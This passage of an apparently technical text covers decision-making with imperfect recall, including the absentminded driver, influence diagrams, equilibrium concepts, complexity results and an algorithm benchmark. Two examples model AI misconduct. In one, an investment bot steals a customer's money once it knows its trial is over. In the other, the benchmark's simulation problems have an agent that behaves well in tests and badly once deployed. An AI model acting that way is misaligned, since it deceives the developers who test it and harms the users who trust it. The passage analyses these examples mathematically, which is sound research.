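Replacing the last rule of any policy with that best one cannot lower the expected utility. The last decision then works like a chance node with known probabilities, and the decision before it becomes the last one. Repeating the replacement back to the first step turns any policy into the backward-induction policy without lowering its expected utility, so no policy does better than backward induction.

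The one-shot deviation principle gives a way to check whether a policy is optimal. A one-shot deviation changes the action in one situation and keeps the policy everywhere else. With perfect recall and a finite number of steps, a policy is optimal from every situation onward if and only if no one-shot deviation raises the expected utility from the situation where it occurs.

To see why, suppose that another policy did better from some situation onward. The two policies agree after the last step at which they differ, so each departure at that step is a one-shot deviation, and undoing it does not lower utility. Undoing the remaining departures in the same way, from last to first, restores the original policy without lowering utility, so the other policy cannot have been better.

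The argument assumes that the decision problem has a last step. Suppose it has none, and an agent receives 1 if it never quits and 0 otherwise. A policy of quitting at every step passes the test, because continuing once and quitting at the next step still gives 0. If rewards are bounded and the agent discounts them exponentially, the principle also holds without a last step, because distant rewards add very little to the total.

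The test must also cover situations that the policy never reaches. Suppose the robot plans to go to the lower row and continue there, but would turn back if it were on the path. This policy is worth 4, while the optimum is 4.5. Changing only the first rule gains nothing, because the robot would go up the path and then turn back. Changing only the second rule also gains nothing, because the robot already continues in the lower row and never visits the path. The policy is therefore a multiselves equilibrium: no single decision rule can be improved while the others stay fixed. It fails the one-shot test, however, because a robot standing on the path would gain by continuing.

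### Two steps that must match

When an agent forgets its earlier action, it can get stuck even in situations that it does reach. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, give an example in which an agent goes left or right twice. By step 2 it has forgotten what it did at step 1. The utilities are as follows:

| | Right at step 2 | Left at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right at step 1 | 2 | 0 |
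| Left at step 1 | 0 | 1 |

The best policy is to go right both times. But going left both times is also a multiselves equilibrium. If the agent expects to go left at step 2, then at step 1 it gets 1 by going left and 0 by going right. If it assumes at step 2 that it went left at step 1, it again gets 1 by going left and 0 by going right.

Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities of going right at steps 1 and 2. The expected utility is

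$$V = 2pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

A third equilibrium is at $p = q = 1/3$. Each action then has an expected utility of 2/3 at either step, so changing the policy at only one step doesn't help, and the agent does even worse than with left-left. Every optimal policy is a multiselves equilibrium, since no change can improve on it, but not every equilibrium is optimal.

The loss has no upper limit. If matching right gives a utility of $\lambda$ instead of 2, left-left still gives 1 and is still an equilibrium, so the agent loses $\lambda - 1$. However, a large $\lambda$ makes the bad equilibrium easier to leave. If the agent assigns probability $p$ to having gone right at step 1, going right at step 2 is better when $\lambda p > 1 - p$, or $p > 1/(1+\lambda)$. This threshold is 1/3 for $\lambda = 2$ and 1/100 for $\lambda = 99$. But an agent that is certain it went left has no reason to switch, however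 large $\lambda$ is.

Tewolde and colleagues explain that this kind of equilibrium assumes an agent in one situation has no influence over what it does in the others. An agent that could choose its whole policy in advance would choose right-right and would need no memory to carry it out, so the loss comes from choosing the rule for each situation separately.

Choosing each action separately works if the agent remembers at step 2 what it did at step 1. An information link from the first action to the second decision represents this memory. Working backward from step 2, the agent goes right if it went right before, which gives a utility of 2 instead of 0, and left if it went left before, which gives 1 instead of 0. Going right at step 1 therefore leads to 2 and going left leads to 1, so the agent goes right.

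The link alone does not remove the bad equilibrium. If the rule for step 2 is to go left whatever happened at step 1, then left is the best action at step 1, and the instruction for what to do after right is never used. The repair works because backward induction also requires a good action at step 2 after right.

How much a mistake in an unlikely situation matters depends on whether the agent measures expected utility from the start or from that situation. Tewolde and colleagues consider an agent that can remember its first action but plans to go right at step 2 whatever it did at step 1. It goes left at step 1 with only a small probability $\varepsilon$. Once it has gone left, it would gain 1 by going left again. Measured from the start, the same change gains only $\varepsilon$. They prefer to measure from the start for artificial agents and teams, because such an agent should care about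 how its actions affect overall expected utility. This also avoids the question of what an agent should believe in a situation it was certain not to reach. The drawback is that a bad rule for such a situation doesn't lower expected utility measured from the start, so the agent has no reason to correct it.

In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) propose a stricter equilibrium that fills this gap. They look at nearby policies that give every action positive probability, and divide the gain from a change by the probability of reaching the situation where it applies. The gain of $\varepsilon$ then counts as 1 again. For a single agent with perfect recall, only optimal policies meet the stricter condition.

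### Limited-memory influence diagrams

Traditional influence diagrams assume that the agent never forgets, even where the modeller has left out the links that would show this. In a limited-memory influence diagram, the links into a decision node show exactly what the agent knows when making that decision. Lauritzen and Nilsson's *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* introduced these diagrams for forgetful agents and for groups whose members cannot share everything they know.

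Their main example is a farmer who raises a pig for four months and then sells it. A healthy pig sells for 1,000 Danish kroner and an ill one for 300. In each of the first three months a vet tests the pig, and the farmer can pay 100 kroner for an injection. The test is positive for 80% of ill pigs and 10% of healthy ones. The pig is ill in the first month with probability 0.1. From one month to the next, a healthy pig falls ill with probability 0.2, or 0.1 if treated, and an ill pig stays ill with probability 0.9, or 0.5 if treated. The farmer keeps no records, so each decision can depend only on the pig's age and the current test result.

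Lauritzen and Nilsson search for a good policy with an algorithm they call single policy updating. Their "policy" is a decision rule in the present terminology, so the algorithm changes one decision rule at a time:

1. Start with some rule at every decision node, such as tossing a coin.
2. Remove the rule at one node and keep the others.
3. For each situation the agent can face at that node, find the action with the highest expected utility given the other rules.
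4. Put the new rule in place and move to the next node.
5. Stop when a full cycle through the nodes no longer raises the expected utility.

For the pig, they update the last month first:

| Rule updated | New rule | Expected utility in kroner |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Toss a coin every month | 644 |
| Month 3 | Treat if the test is positive | 667 |
| Month 2 | Treat if the test is positive | 690 |
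| Month 1 | Never treat | 727 |

A second cycle changes nothing. Checking all 64 deterministic policies confirms that 727 is the best a farmer without records can do.

If each update picks a deterministic rule, the algorithm always stops, because no update lowers the expected utility and there are only finitely many such rules. It stops at a policy that no change of a single rule can improve, which is a multiselves equilibrium. In the matching example, an agent that starts with left-left therefore stops immediately. If the agent instead starts with a coin toss at each step, going right at step 1 has an expected utility of 1 and going left has 1/2. It therefore switches to right at step 1, and then does the same at step 2. Lauritzen and Nilsson recommend random starting rules for this reason, but such rules do not always lead to the best policy.

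### When updating finds the best policy

In some diagrams, the modeller can find the best decision rules one node at a time. Lauritzen and Nilsson call a decision node extremal if, given the information and action at that node, the other decisions and the information available at them provide no further evidence about the utilities that node can affect. An extremal node has a rule that is best whatever the other rules are. The modeller can find that rule, use it to turn the node into a chance node, and then look for another extremal node. The diagram is soluble if this can be repeated until no decision nodes remain.

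Nilsson and Lauritzen (2000) prove in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* that every influence diagram without forgetting is soluble. At each decision, the agent already knows all of its earlier observations and actions, so they cannot provide further evidence. For these diagrams, Madsen and Nilsson (2001), in *Solving Influence Diagrams using HUGIN, Shafer-Shenoy and Lazy Propagation*, start with uniformly random decision rules and update them from the last decision to the first. This is backward induction, and it reaches the optimum after updating each rule once.

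Solubility does not require the agent to remember everything. The orchard diagram has no link from the first action to the second decision, but it is soluble because the robot's current place is all that matters for the rest of its reward.

The starting rules and the order of updates can affect the result even in a soluble diagram. If the robot's starting policy is to go to the lower row and to turn back on the path, the algorithm stops at 4. It can also stop there after a random start if the robot updates its first rule first. With a coin toss at the second step, the path is worth 2.25 and the lower row is worth 3, so the robot chooses the lower row. Its action on the path then makes no difference, and the next update may set it to turning back. Lauritzen and Nilsson avoid this by starting with rules that give every action a positive probability and working backward from the last decision.

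The farmer's diagram without records is not soluble. Earlier tests and treatments would be evidence about the pig's health, and how they bear on the current decision depends on the earlier rules. When there are too many policies to check, adding links can show how far the algorithm's answer could be from the best. Lauritzen and Nilsson add links so that the farmer knows the pig's true health, test result and treatment from the previous month. This is unrealistic, but it makes the diagram soluble, with an optimum of 732 kroner. Extra information cannot lower the optimum, so no farmer without records can beat the algorithm's 727 by more than 5 kroner.

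### Testing which rules depend on each other

A modeller can also find these dependencies by drawing relevance arrows between decision rules. Koller and Milch use a test called s-reachability, which needs only the graph, to work out where the arrows go.

The test looks for paths along which one variable can provide evidence about another. A path may follow arrows in either direction. Given a set of known variables, it is active if two conditions hold:

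- Wherever two arrowheads meet on the path, the variable there, or one of its descendants, is known.
- Every other variable between the ends of the path is unknown.

One can test whether the rule at decision $D'$ matters to decision $D$ by adding a new parent to $D'$ that represents the rule. $D'$ is s-reachable from $D$ if, given $D$ and the information at $D$, an active path runs from the new parent to a utility that $D$ can affect. The best rule at $D$ can depend on the rule at $D'$ only if $D'$ is s-reachable from $D$, and if it is, the best rule does depend on it for at least some choice of probabilities and utilities.

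In the matching example without memory, both actions have arrows into the utility node. A path runs from the rule at step 2 through the second action to the utility, and nothing blocks it, because the agent doesn't know the second action at step 1. The same holds with the steps swapped. Each rule is therefore relevant to the other, so the relevance arrows form a loop. Adding a link from the first action to the second decision means the agent knows its first action at step 2. This blocks the path from the first rule and removes the loop.

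The diagram with the link therefore has sufficient recall. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) treats sufficient recall and solubility as two names for the same condition. Without a loop, the agent can always find a decision whose best rule doesn't depend on any rule it hasn't yet settled.

Relevance arrows can form a loop even when the agent remembers its earlier action. Suppose that an agent sees at step 1 whether it will rain, which has probability 1/2, and leaves itself a red or a green mark. At step 2 it sees only the mark and decides whether to take an umbrella. Its utility is 1 if the choice suits the weather and 0 otherwise. What a red mark means depends on the rule at step 1, and whether the mark is useful depends on the rule at step 2, so each rule is relevant to the other. In the graph, the arrows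 from the first rule and from the weather meet at the mark, and the path through it is active because the agent knows the mark.

The agent can get 1 by using a different mark for each kind of weather. If it always leaves a red mark and never takes the umbrella, it gets 1/2. From there, changing only the marks doesn't help, because the agent ignores them, and changing only how it responds to them doesn't help, because they are always red. Starting with random rules doesn't fix this. If the choice at step 2 is random, every way of leaving marks is equally good, so the first update doesn't favour a useful one.

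Similar tests identify information that a decision can ignore. With one common utility, a modeller can delete the links from such information to the decision without lowering the best attainable value. *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (Milch and Koller, 2008) shows that this deletion can do harm when there are several agents. In its example, a robot cares only about eating where a movie star eats, and the star wants good food. Only the robot knows which restaurant is better, and the star sees where the robot goes. Both do well if the robot picks the better restaurant and the star follows. Food quality is ignorable for the robot, but deleting the link from food quality to the robot's decision removes the equilibrium that both prefer.

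### Teams

A group of people with the same goal but different information faces the same problem as a forgetful agent. *Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis* (Detwarasiti and Shachter, 2005) represents a team whose members agree on beliefs and preferences as a single rational individual with imperfect recall. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed team theory, the general theory of such groups, in the 1950s and 1960s.

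A team's policy is person-by-person optimal if no member can improve the common result by changing only their own decision rule. When each member makes one decision, this is the same condition as a multiselves equilibrium. Two people who cannot communicate can get stuck at left-left, as the forgetful agent does.

Radner found conditions under which a person-by-person optimal policy is best for the whole team. Actions must be quantities that can vary continuously, what each member observes must not depend on what the others do, and the payoff must be a smooth, concave function of all the actions together. With such a payoff, if no member can improve the result by changing their own action alone, the team can't improve it by changing several actions together. The expected utility in the matching example is not concave. It has a saddle point at $p = q = 1/3$, where raising both probabilities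 together, or lowering both together, increases it.

Even when the payoff is concave, a person-by-person optimum can fall short of the joint optimum if the payoff is not smooth. Suppose two people lift a table with efforts $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1, and the payoff is $\min(x, y) - (x+y)/4$. This function is concave but has a sharp ridge where the efforts are equal. When both efforts are zero, the payoff is 0, and either person would lower it by lifting alone, so zero effort is person-by-person optimal. If both lift with full effort, the payoff is 1/2.

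### The difficulty of finding the best policy

If a single agent has perfect recall, an algorithm can find its best policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the decision tree. The problem is generally NP-hard when the agent lacks perfect recall, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2011), in *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams*, prove that the difficulty arises even in simple diagrams. They describe a game in which players take turns adding a ball to an urn or removing one, without knowing what is in the urn or what the others did. The urn holds at most two balls, and the players want it to be empty at the end. Diagrams of this shape have no loops, even ignoring the direction of the arrows, and their variables have at most three values. Deciding whether some policy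 exceeds a given expected utility in such diagrams is still NP-complete. But if each player can see the urn before acting, the earlier moves become irrelevant and backward induction works.

Mauá and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that comes as close to the optimum as desired for tree-like diagrams whose variables have a limited number of values. If the number of values has no limit, probably no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even an approximation within a fixed factor. Many individual problems can still be solved exactly. Their exact algorithm, which discards partial policies as soon as others dominate them, solved randomly generated diagrams with up to 150 variables and $10^{64}$ policies.

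A multiselves equilibrium is easier to find than an optimal policy. According to Tewolde and colleagues, a polynomial-time algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium for a single agent, at least if the agent never unknowingly faces the same decision twice and the permitted error is not extremely small. Approximating the best attainable value, however, is NP-hard even if the permitted error is as large as an eighth of the range of payoffs. An algorithm that improves one rule at a time therefore avoids a hard problem, but it may end with a policy much worse than the optimal one.

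### What forgetting costs

Developers sometimes make artificial agents forget on purpose. Tewolde and colleagues mention poker programs that drop unimportant details of past play to save computation, and a driving assistant that must judge a driver's skill without storing data about the person. Berker and colleagues measure the loss from such forgetting by the value of recall, which is the agent's utility with perfect recall divided by its utility without it. Payoffs in their model are never negative.

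Perfect recall restores only what the agent once knew. In one of their games, the best attainable utility is 2/3 for the forgetful agent, 3/2 with perfect recall, and 2 if the agent also learns the outcome of a chance event that it never observed. The value of recall is therefore $\frac{3/2}{2/3} = 2.25$, and the further gain from 3/2 to 2 comes from new information.

For an agent that follows its best policy, forgetting can reduce expected utility only if chance plays a part or the agent is absentminded, meaning that it cannot tell whether it has already faced the present decision. Otherwise, the agent can pick the best outcome in advance and assign the required action to each situation on the way there. The value of recall in the matching example is therefore 1. Van Merwijk and colleagues make the same point about the link from the first action to the second decision, which passes their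 graph test for useful information but has no value to an agent that can fix its first action in advance.

Memory can be valuable when a game involves chance. Berker and colleagues imagine a player called Dory, who sees one of $n$ options drawn uniformly at random and must then choose that option twice. She gets 1 if both choices are right and 0 otherwise, but she forgets the option after the first choice. If she remembered it, she could always get 1, but as it is she can only guess the second time, so her best expected payoff is $1/n$.

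No problem of this kind with the same number of chance outcomes can have a higher value of recall than Dory's. With perfect recall, the best expected utility is a sum of $n$ terms, one for each course that chance can take. A forgetful agent can at least plan for the course with the largest term. This secures at least $1/n$ of the sum, so the value of recall is at most $n$. It can be far smaller. A farmer who keeps records can earn 729 kroner from the pig instead of 727, so the value of recall is only about 1.003.

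These limits apply to the best policy, not to bad equilibria. Berker and colleagues also bound how bad equilibria can be, for problems in which adopting the rules of some good policy one at a time secures a reasonable share of the optimum, whatever the other rules are. In the matching example, switching only one step from left to right gives a reward of 0, so no bound of this kind stays useful as the reward for right-right grows.

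If a developer can restore only some of an agent's memories, finding the most valuable ones to restore is NP-hard, even with a tool that instantly returns the best attainable utility for any choice of memories.

When other players are involved, perfect recall can leave everyone worse off. Berker and colleagues describe an investment bot whose customer, Alice, starts with a free trial. She leaves if the bot misbehaves during the trial. Otherwise, she gives it access to her money, which it could then steal. A bot that cannot tell whether the trial is over behaves well both during and after it, because misbehaving might get it caught in the trial. Alice can therefore trust it, and both profit. With perfect recall, the bot would behave during the trial and steal afterwards, so Alice would foresee the theft and never sign up.

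## One decision rule used at several time steps

In the matching example, an agent that forgot its first action could still plan to go left at step 1 and right at step 2, because each step had its own decision rule. Some agents can't use a different rule at each step. A program with no clock and no record of its past responds to the same input in the same way at every step, and a person who can't tell whether they have already faced a decision has to approach it the same way each time. A model of such an agent needs one decision rule for several steps.

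### The shared-rule constraint

Suppose that decision nodes $D_1, \dots, D_n$ offer the same actions and the same possible information. The agent has a shared decision rule if

$$\pi_{D_1} = \pi_{D_2} = \dots = \pi_{D_n} = \pi$$

The agent chooses the decision rule $\pi$ once but draws an action from it separately at each step. If $\pi$ gives "right" a probability of 0.7, the agent may go right at step 1 and left at step 2.

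A shared rule is different from a shared goal. The agent in the matching example has one goal but uses two rules, while two firms that run copies of the same trading program share a rule, each with its own goal. When an agent uses the same rule at several time steps, it has fewer policies to rank, but its goal still determines how it ranks them.

Requiring the agent to use the same rule at both steps lowers its best expected utility in some problems but not in others. In the matching example, an agent that goes right with probability $p$ at both steps has an expected utility of $2p^2 + (1-p)^2$. This reaches 2 at $p = 1$, which is as good as the agent can do with separate rules. Suppose instead that the agent gets 1 for going in different directions and 0 otherwise. With separate rules it can always get 1, but with a shared rule its expected utility is $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/2.

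The constraint matters only if the agent can have the same information at two different steps. The orchard robot sees where it is and never visits the same place twice, so a single rule that maps places to actions would work as well as two separate rules. Similarly, a rule that takes the date as an input can prescribe a different action every day.

### The absentminded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) introduced the standard example in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A highway has two exits that look the same, and a driver who reaches one cannot remember whether they have already passed another. Taking the first exit gives a utility of 0, taking the second gives 4, and taking neither gives 1.

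With a separate rule for each exit, the driver would continue at the first and leave at the second, for a utility of 4. If the driver must use the same rule at both exits and cannot randomise, the best policy is to always continue, which gives 1, while always exiting gives 0.

A driver who continues with probability $p$ at each exit does better:

$$V(p) = (1-p)\cdot 0 + p(1-p)\cdot 4 + p^2 \cdot 1 = 4p - 3p^2$$

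The slope, $4 - 6p$, is zero at $p = 2/3$. The expected utility there is 4/3, as Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* also calculates. On average, the driver then leaves at the first exit on 3 trips out of 9, at the second on 2, and at neither on 4. The value of recall is $4 \div (4/3) = 3$, even though the road involves no chance.

The driver has to randomise separately at each exit. Tossing a coin before the trip to choose between always exiting and always continuing gives a payoff of 0 or 1, and the driver never takes the second exit. The earlier example with two switches was the reverse, since a lottery over whole policies could match the switches but separate tosses could not.

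Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, give the practical example of a developer who installs a recommendation system on many phones, which cannot communicate with the developer or each other for a day. If the system's rule is deterministic, every user sees the same content and the developer learns little, whereas a random rule lets the phones try out different content.

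### The driver's apparent change of mind

Piccione and Rubinstein saw a paradox in the driver's reasoning on the road. Suppose the driver plans to continue at both exits, without randomising, which is worth 1. Every trip then passes both exits, so at an exit the driver gives each a probability of 1/2. Exiting now seems worth $\tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 4 = 2$, which is better than the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein emphasise that the driver has learned nothing new and has the same preferences as before. The reasoning also leads back to continuing, because a driver who would exit at any exit must be at the first one, where continuing is better.

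Randomising does not remove the problem by itself. With $p = 2/3$, a trip always passes the first exit and passes the second with probability 2/3, which makes 5/3 exits on average. The driver can therefore take the probability of being at the first exit to be $1 \div 5/3 = 3/5$. Suppose the driver now reconsiders the rule, using this belief, and looks for a new probability $q$ of continuing at the present exit and at any later one. With $\alpha$ as the belief in being at the first exit, the expected utility is

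$$\alpha\,(4q - 3q^2) + (1-\alpha)(4 - 3q)$$

which is highest at $q = (7\alpha - 3)/(6\alpha)$. For $\alpha = 3/5$ this gives $q = 1/3$ instead of 2/3. The change appears to raise the expected utility from 1.6 to 1.8, but a driver who uses 1/3 on every trip gets an average of 1 instead of 4/3. A driver who kept revising the rule in this way, adjusting the belief each time, would settle at $q = 4/9$ and get about 1.19.

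Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations at the planning stage and on the road are different but not inconsistent. They argue that the driver at an exit controls only the present action. Wittbrodt (2026), in *Bargaining with Absentmindedness*, explains that, on their argument, the driver cannot choose the actions at both exits at once and will forget any departure from the rule. The driver should therefore compare exiting and continuing now, assuming that the original rule applies at the other exit.

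With $p = 2/3$, a driver who reaches the second exit and follows the rule there expects $\tfrac13 \cdot 4 + \tfrac23 \cdot 1 = 2$. The two actions then have these values:

- Exiting now: $\tfrac35 \cdot 0 + \tfrac25 \cdot 4 = 1.6$.
- Continuing now: $\tfrac35 \cdot 2 + \tfrac25 \cdot 1 = 1.6$.

Neither action is better, so the driver has no reason to depart from the rule. For a general $p$, the expected utility of continuing minus that of exiting is $(4 - 6p)/(1 + p)$, which is zero only at the optimal rule. The figure of 1.6 is higher than 4/3 because it is an average over exits reached, not over trips, so trips that reach both exits, the only ones with positive utility, count twice.

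This test also explains the case without randomness, where no deterministic rule passes it. A driver who always exits would gain by continuing once. A driver who always continues has a reason to exit on a given occasion, correctly indicating that a rule with $p$ slightly below 1 would be better.

In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry contrast the driver with someone whose behaviour does change. A passenger can buy a \$30 lottery ticket at each of two points on a journey, X and Y, but cannot tell them apart. Half of all journeys end after X, and half of the rest end with a prize of \$100 for each ticket. A ticket bought at X wins with probability 1/4, so it is a bad buy, as it would be at the start of the journey. A ticket bought at Y wins with probability 1/2 and is a good buy. Buying at both points is worth

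$$\tfrac12(-30) + \tfrac14(-60) + \tfrac14(200 - 60) = 5$$

dollars. The passenger therefore turns down a ticket at the start and buys one later. This doesn't break a plan, because buying at X and Y was already the best shared rule for the journey.

A later article, *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, accepts that the driver evaluates the strategy differently once on the road, even though the driver expected to get there, but concludes that the danger of abandoning the strategy is only apparent. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their response to the first critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) say that they had meant to expose problems with the usual model of imperfect recall. The two sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether a driver who reconsiders at one exit should treat the action at the other as open to change too.

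### Changing the action once or everywhere

Two theories of rational choice give different answers to that question. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects. Exiting now doesn't cause the driver to exit elsewhere, so the driver assumes that the old rule applies at every other visit. Evidential decision theory treats an action as evidence about related choices. A driver who exits now has reason to think they act the same way whenever they face this decision, so the driver assumes that a departure from the rule applies at every visit.

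The theories have to be combined with a way of forming beliefs. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters wake a sleeper once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking. Thirders hold that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of 1/3, because one waking in three follows heads. Halvers say 1/2, because she always expected to wake and has learned nothing about the coin.

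Piccione and Rubinstein had already introduced general versions of both ways of forming beliefs, for any situation $I$ that an agent may face more than once. Tewolde and colleagues call them generalised thirding and generalised double halving. Generalised thirding assigns a probability to each position $h$ in the situation:

$$P(\text{at } h \mid \text{in } I) = \frac{P(h)}{\text{expected number of visits to } I}$$

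Generalised double halving assigns a probability to each complete course of events $z$ that includes the situation:

$$P(z \mid \text{in } I) = \frac{P(z)}{\text{probability of visiting } I \text{ at least once}}$$

For the driver, the first denominator is 5/3 and the second is 1. A double halver at an exit therefore gives every possible trip the same probability as they did before setting out.

Two of the four combinations of belief and decision theory support the best plan:

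| | Departure applies only now | Departure applies everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Thirding | Both actions are worth 1.6, so the driver keeps $p = 2/3$ | The driver prefers $1/3$ |
| Double halving | Continuing is worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so the driver continues | The driver keeps $p = 2/3$ |

A thirder prefers 1/3 when they keep the belief of 3/5 while changing the rule for both exits. If the driver also adjusts the belief to fit each new rule, the best choice seems to be about 0.53, which is still wrong. In both cases the driver gives extra weight to long trips twice, once through the belief and again by changing the action at both exits.

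A causal double halver makes the opposite mistake. In the table's calculation, the driver divides each trip's probability equally among the exits passed on that trip. This makes the probability of being at the first exit 2/3, so continuing looks better than it should.

Tewolde and colleagues therefore pair thirding with causal decision theory and double halving with evidential decision theory. In their 2024 paper, they also mention testing such pairings by whether the agent can avoid a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss.

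The evidential pairing works because the agent compares new rules by their expected utility over complete courses of events, as it did when planning. The causal pairing works because the effects of changing the rule at the two exits cancel out. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be separate probabilities of continuing at the two exits, so that the expected utility is $4p_1 - 3p_1p_2$. At $p_1 = p_2 = 2/3$, the slope is $4 - 3p_2 = 2$ with respect to $p_1$ and $-3p_1 = -2$ with respect to $p_2$. Continuing slightly more often would therefore help at the first exit and do equal harm at the second, and a driver who cannot tell the exits apart has to change both probabilities together.

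In general, when an agent slightly changes a rule it uses at several time steps, the effect on expected utility is the sum of the effects of changing each use alone. Thirding weights each use correctly in this sum because it makes the agent's degree of belief that it is at a position proportional to how often it is there.

### Evidential and causal equilibria

A policy is an evidential equilibrium if the agent cannot raise its expected utility by changing its rule for one situation every time that situation occurs. It is a causal equilibrium if the agent cannot gain by departing from the rule on a single occasion in any situation, when it weights its possible positions as in thirding. If no situation can occur twice in one run, the two conditions are the same, and both describe the multiselves equilibrium from the previous section.

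Every optimal policy is an evidential equilibrium. Every evidential equilibrium is also a causal equilibrium, because if departing from the rule at one time step would raise expected utility, a small change to the rule at every time step would raise it too.

Neither statement holds in reverse. Going left twice in the matching example is an evidential equilibrium but not an optimal policy. Tewolde and colleagues show that a causal equilibrium need not be evidential, using a longer highway on which the driver gets 6 for taking the third of three identical exits and 0 otherwise. If the driver continues with probability $c$ at each exit, the expected utility is $6c^2(1-c)$. A driver who always exits gains nothing by continuing once, because the trip then ends at the second exit. Always exiting is therefore a causal equilibrium, with expected utility 0. It is not an evidential equilibrium, because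 continuing with probability 1/2 at every exit gives 0.75. The best rule, $c = 2/3$, gives 8/9.

The same example shows why an evidential test has to include random rules. Always continuing is also worth 0, so a driver who compared only the two deterministic rules would see nothing to gain by switching. An evidential equilibrium is always optimal if an agent faces only one kind of situation, as this driver does, because the rule for that situation is the whole policy.

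The causal test is a straight-line approximation to expected utility measured from the start, and it can be far off for large changes. At $p = 1$ on the two-exit highway, where the driver always continues, the utility is 1 and the slope is $-2$. The approximation therefore gives always exiting a value of 3, when its actual value is 0. The test is still right that the driver should continue a little less often.

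### The difficulty of finding each kind of policy

The expected utility of a policy is a polynomial in the probabilities of its actions, with powers such as $p^2$ where a rule can apply more than once in the same run. The 2023 paper also shows how to build a decision problem that matches any given polynomial, so finding the best policy is as hard as maximising polynomials in general. The problem is NP-hard even when the agent faces only one kind of situation and no run lasts more than three moves.

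Causal equilibria correspond to Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) points of the polynomial. At such a point, no small shift in the probabilities raises expected utility at a positive initial rate. An algorithm can search for these points by repeatedly adjusting the probabilities in the direction that increases expected utility fastest.

Some problems have only equilibria with irrational probabilities, so researchers usually ask how hard it is to come within a permitted error. The results for a single agent depend on how small that error is:

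| Goal | Moderate precision | Very high precision |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a policy can reach a given utility | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Find an evidential equilibrium, with a limited number of actions per situation | Polynomial time | PLS-complete |
| Find a causal equilibrium | Polynomial time | CLS-complete |

The error may shrink only polynomially as the problem grows at moderate precision, and exponentially at very high precision. PLS contains problems that an algorithm can solve by repeatedly moving to a better neighbouring candidate until there is none. CLS contains similar problems with continuous variables. Researchers believe that the hardest problems in both classes have no polynomial-time algorithm, though NP-hard problems are probably harder.

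Without the limit on the number of actions, no polynomial-time algorithm can find an evidential equilibrium, even at moderate precision, unless NP equals ZPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve without error in polynomial time on average. Causal equilibria are also easier to check, because the agent only needs to compare its deterministic actions in each situation, whereas checking an evidential equilibrium requires searching over all randomised rules.

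### A benchmark of 61 problems

These results describe the worst case. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well algorithms do in practice on 61 problems of three kinds.

In the simulation problems, developers test an agent before deploying it, and the agent cannot tell a test from real use. If it ever misbehaves in a test, the run ends, by default with a utility of 0. In one small example, there are at most two tests, and each goes ahead with probability 4/5; otherwise the developers deploy the agent. Once deployed, the agent gets 10 for behaving badly and 1 for behaving well. If it behaves well with probability $g$, its expected utility is

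$$(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g^2)(10 - 9g)$$

The first factor is the probability of reaching deployment. The agent does best at $g \approx 0.55$, with a utility of about 2.43, so the tests make it behave well more than half the time. Always behaving badly gives a utility of only 2, but it is a causal equilibrium because a small increase in good behaviour from there gains utility at a rate of 1.6 by passing single tests and loses it at a rate of 1.8 in deployment.

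The detection problems resemble the game Battleship. An agent searches a network for hidden groups of suitable candidates, such as blood donors. It remembers the suitable candidates it finds but has to forget the unsuitable ones for privacy, so it may pick one of those again. The third kind of problem consists of randomly generated decision trees, with between 4 and 15 levels and 3 to 5 actions per decision.

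The researchers compared three approaches:

- Gurobi, a commercial program, searches for a policy that is optimal overall.
- Gradient methods move the probabilities in the direction that raises expected utility fastest. The tests included ordinary gradient descent, an "optimistic" variant, and AMSGrad, which adapts its steps to earlier slopes.
- Regret matching keeps a running total, for each action, of how much better that action would have done than the current rule. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. A variant called RM+ resets negative totals to zero, and both versions also have a "predictive" form.

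The gradient methods and regret matching search for causal equilibria. The researchers ran each method from 12 random starting points on every problem, usually for up to four hours, and reported the median result. They tried 4 step sizes for each form of gradient descent and 27 settings for AMSGrad, and kept whichever converged fastest. Regret matching has no settings to adjust.

| Algorithm | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it reached the best value of any algorithm |
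|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| RM+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Gurobi failed to finish on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 nodes and on other problems with more than about 20,000. RM+ was often much faster than gradient descent. On a simulation problem with 4 million nodes, RM+ took 7 minutes and gradient descent took 45, and both reached the same utility. AMSGrad converged most often, but sometimes to a worse policy. On a detection problem with 2.2 million nodes, AMSGrad finished in 23 minutes with a utility of 15.87, while regret matching took over two hours and reached 16.36. The predictive forms, which help in two-player zero-sum games, brought no clear benefit here.

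In the detailed results, whenever Gurobi finished and so established the optimum, the other algorithms had also found an optimal policy. But on a random tree with 42,000 nodes, Gurobi found a policy worth 0.69 before running out of time, compared with 0.65 for RM+ and 0.55 for gradient descent. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem in which both gradient descent and regret matching converge to a causal equilibrium arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

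### Shared rules in dealings with others

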